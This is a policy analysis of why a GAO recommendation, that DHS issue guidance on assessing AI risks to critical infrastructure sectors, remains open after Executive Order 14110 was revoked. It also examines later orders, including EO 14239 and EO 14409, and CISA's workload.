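President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, nine days before the second round of assessments was due. Agencies no longer had to assess AI risks every year and send the results to DHS. The revocation also ended the order's process for turning DHS's voluntary guidelines into binding rules for operators.

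The revocation did not bar agencies from finishing their assessments, so an agency with a nearly complete draft could still have sent it to CISA. GAO's later note on the recommendation does not mention a second round, but that is weak evidence that there was none, because the first-round assessments are not public either.

On March 13, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, DHS ended coordination mechanisms that had supported partnerships between government and industry since 2006. It also directed federal agencies to hand most of their infrastructure risk management functions to the states. On March 18, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14239* (2025), which gave state and local governments a larger role in preparing for disasters and attacks. GAO dates the order March 21, the day the Federal Register published it.

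Executive Order 14239 gave the national security adviser 180 days, until mid-September 2025, to review all critical infrastructure policies and recommend which to revise, rescind or replace. The order lists NSM-22 among the policies to review but does not suspend it. CISA officials told GAO that the executive branch had stopped activities under NSM-22 after the order came out, pending the review. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), the review was still under way in June 2026, nine months past the deadline, and the memorandum was no longer on the White House's public website.

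One part of Executive Order 14239 supports GAO's recommendation. It calls for a National Risk Register that "identifies, articulates, and quantifies natural and malign risks" to infrastructure, with the figures used to inform federal budgets and investment by states and companies. To include AI risks in the register, officials would have to estimate their likelihood and impact, and the 17 assessments lacked those estimates.

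The order does not mention AI, and its categories of natural and malign risks cover some AI risks better than others. An intruder who feeds false readings to a water utility's dosing model is a malign risk, but officials could easily leave out a pump model that makes bad forecasts because its builders trained it poorly, since that risk is neither natural nor malign. The register was due in November 2025. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the policy documents the order had assigned to the national security adviser were still unavailable.

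### Why the recommendation is still open

GAO lists the recommendation as open in a status note based on information from February 2026. DHS attributes the delay to the pause of NSM-22. GAO's account of that explanation does not mention the revocation of Executive Order 14110. DHS expected final interagency guidance in June 2026, which would end the federal review, but the agencies would then need more time to plan and carry out their own work. DHS now estimates that it will complete the recommendation by March 31, 2027, two years after the original date.

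The new estimate already looks optimistic. It allowed about nine months to finish the guidance after the review ended, and the review was still under way in June. If DHS needs the full nine months, each further month of delay in the review will delay the guidance by a month.

DHS has a reasonable argument for waiting. The review could change which agencies lead which sectors, or move more of the work to the states, and CISA would then have to rewrite any guidance built around the old roles. But CISA wrote its first template months before NSM-22 existed, so it did not need the memorandum to advise agencies on AI risk. It could also send out the missing NIST scales and tables while the review continues, because they have little to do with roles. They would be the same whether the Environmental Protection Agency or a state government assessed the water utility.

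GAO does close recommendations when later events make them invalid. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), a letter to DHS about the recommendations that most need the secretary's attention, describes one such case. GAO closed a recommendation about the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a DHS program for security at high-risk chemical plants, as no longer valid because the program's legal authority had expired.

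GAO has kept the AI recommendation open. One could argue that it should close this one too, because the order was revoked and agencies no longer have to submit the assessments the guidance was for. GAO does not explain why it treats the two recommendations differently, but there is a sensible distinction. DHS could not run the chemical program without a law authorizing it, but it can still advise other agencies on assessing AI risk, and those agencies still have a legal duty to assess risks to their sectors. DHS also continues to give a completion date, and GAO still thinks the guidance would help agencies assess AI risks.

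"Open" means only that DHS has not yet done what GAO recommended and that GAO has not withdrawn the recommendation. DHS may have a draft ready, or nobody may be working on one.

GAO does not appear to be pressing hard on this recommendation. In May 2025, GAO gave priority to 39 of DHS's 448 open recommendations, and this one was not among the priorities on information technology and cybersecurity. By July 2026, DHS had 507 open recommendations, of which 39 were priorities. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) discusses only some of those 39, and the recommendation on AI guidance is not among those discussed.

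In the same 2026 letter, GAO did press DHS about a similar gap. In March 2024, GAO had recommended that CISA tell sector agencies how to work with others on cyber risks to operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. DHS agreed, but more than two years later GAO reported that CISA had still not issued the guidance. CISA's trouble getting guidance to the sector agencies therefore extends beyond AI, and the revocation cannot fully explain it.

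In January 2026 GAO reported that DHS had carried out 86 percent of the recommendations it received five years earlier, compared with 77 percent across federal agencies. At that rate, a typical recommendation from December 2024 would have a good chance of completion by the end of 2029. The chance for this one is probably lower because the order behind it was revoked within five weeks, which is rare. Congress could improve the odds by holding a hearing, writing the recommendation into law or withholding money, all of which GAO mentions as ways to get its priority recommendations carried out.

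### What sector agencies must still do

A president can revoke an executive order but not a statute, so the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 still requires sector agencies to assess the risks to their sectors. Executive Order 14239 does not change agencies' statutory authority. Because the act does not name AI, an agency could meet its duty with a general assessment that covers AI in a few paragraphs, or perhaps not at all, although omitting AI would be hard to defend in a sector where operators depend on it.

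Four laws and orders bear on the question, and none now in force requires what Executive Order 14110 did.

| Law or order | Names AI | What it calls for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Yes | An assessment of AI risks in each sector, at least once a year | Revoked January 2025 |
| 2021 defense authorization act | No | An assessment of the risks to each sector | In force |
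| Executive Order 14239 (2025) | No | A national register that quantifies risks to infrastructure | In force; register due November 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Yes | A clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and voluntary government access to AI models | In force |

Agencies do not always carry out their legal duties. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), published on November 19, examines how the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration handled cybersecurity under the act's 16 requirements for sector agencies. Both agencies lead the food and agriculture sector, where a 2021 ransomware attack on a meat processor shut some of the world's largest slaughterhouses. They met most of the requirements but fell short on five, all in information sharing and emergency preparedness. Both blamed a lack of staff and resources.

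Since all five shortfalls were in those two areas, GAO apparently accepted the agencies' work on sector risk. Yet the sector's January 2024 AI assessment did not address two of GAO's six activities at all, including the level of risk. These results are compatible because the November review measured cybersecurity in general against the act, while the 2024 review used a stricter and more detailed standard for AI. But they suggest that an agency can satisfy the act without estimating the level of an AI risk.

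The replies to the November review also show how little GAO can do when an agency resists. GAO made five recommendations. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the Food and Drug Administration, agreed with the three addressed to it. The Department of Agriculture rejected the two addressed to it and asked GAO to remove them or direct them elsewhere, but GAO kept them.

### The June 2026 order and the case for voluntary cooperation

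On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order addresses AI and infrastructure security but does not require any agency to assess AI risks in its sector. Its main measures concern finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the National Security Agency and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. CISA also had 30 days to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

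A second set of measures concerns the models themselves. The government is to develop a classified process for testing AI models' cyber capabilities and to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to select partners for early access, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license for new models.

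The administration argues that the United States leads in AI because the government has declined to burden the industry with regulation. It accepts that advanced AI brings new security problems, and it seeks to address them by working with companies to get the most secure technology to users quickly.

A good practical argument for this approach is that when the clearinghouse confirms a flaw in a widely used product and its maker issues a patch, every operator that installs the patch is safer. A risk assessment protects people only if someone acts on it, and the 2024 assessments gave operators little to act on.

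Evidence also supports the concern about regulatory burden. GAO counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations for private companies in nine sectors, issued by 37 agencies. Eighty of them require companies to report incidents, plans or reviews to the government. Several industry participants in GAO's discussion panels complained that duplicate reporting left them less time to respond to incidents or strengthen their systems. This evidence is a stronger argument against further rules for companies than against the old assessments, which federal agencies had to write and for which operators mainly gave their views. Companies would have faced a heavier burden later if the government had made DHS's guidelines mandatory.

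The clearinghouse also covers only part of the assessments' intended scope. It should help against attackers who use AI to find flaws in ordinary software, and it could help protect AI systems that contain such flaws. For example, it might find a weakness in the software that carries sensor readings to the water utility's dosing model. It would not help with the pump model, whose bad forecasts come from poor training, which a patch could not fix. The order has no program for such design failures in critical infrastructure.

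The clearinghouse will need to weigh likelihood against impact when deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, but the order does not provide a method for doing so.

The new programs could still improve future assessments. Tests of AI models' cyber capabilities help show what an attacker with access to those models might be able to do, which assessors need to know when they rate how likely an attack is to start. But the results are classified, and the order provides for sharing them with AI developers and researchers without mentioning most of the sector agencies. The Treasury, DHS and the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, run the process. The order allows for coordination with other agencies but gives no named role to the Department of Energy or the Environmental Protection Agency, which leads the water sector.

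### Consultation, incident data and CISA's capacity

A sector agency assessing AI risks today would still depend on operators for information, but operators may not want competitors or the public to learn how often their systems fail. *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) reports that DHS's removal of the framework for confidential talks drew a backlash from experts and infrastructure operators. In July 2026, DHS proposed a replacement, ANCHOR-CI. Its value for risk assessment will depend largely on whether operators can again discuss failures and near misses in confidence.

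Some of the missing data may come through a separate law. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires CISA to write a rule that makes certain operators report cyber incidents and ransom payments. CISA canceled public meetings on the rule in the spring of 2026 because its funding had lapsed, then rescheduled them for June. As of July, it planned to issue the final rule in September. Reports under the rule could help a sector agency estimate how often attacks succeed, but they would probably miss most AI failures that involve no attacker, such as the pump model's bad forecasts.

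CISA has to finish that rule, help run the clearinghouse and write the guidance that GAO recommended. At the same time, Alger (2026) reports in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*, the agency will reduce services that support critical infrastructure. Executive Order 14409 set deadlines of 30 and 60 days for CISA's new tasks, but the only date for the AI assessment guidance is DHS's own estimate of March 2027, and no pending round of assessments depends on it.
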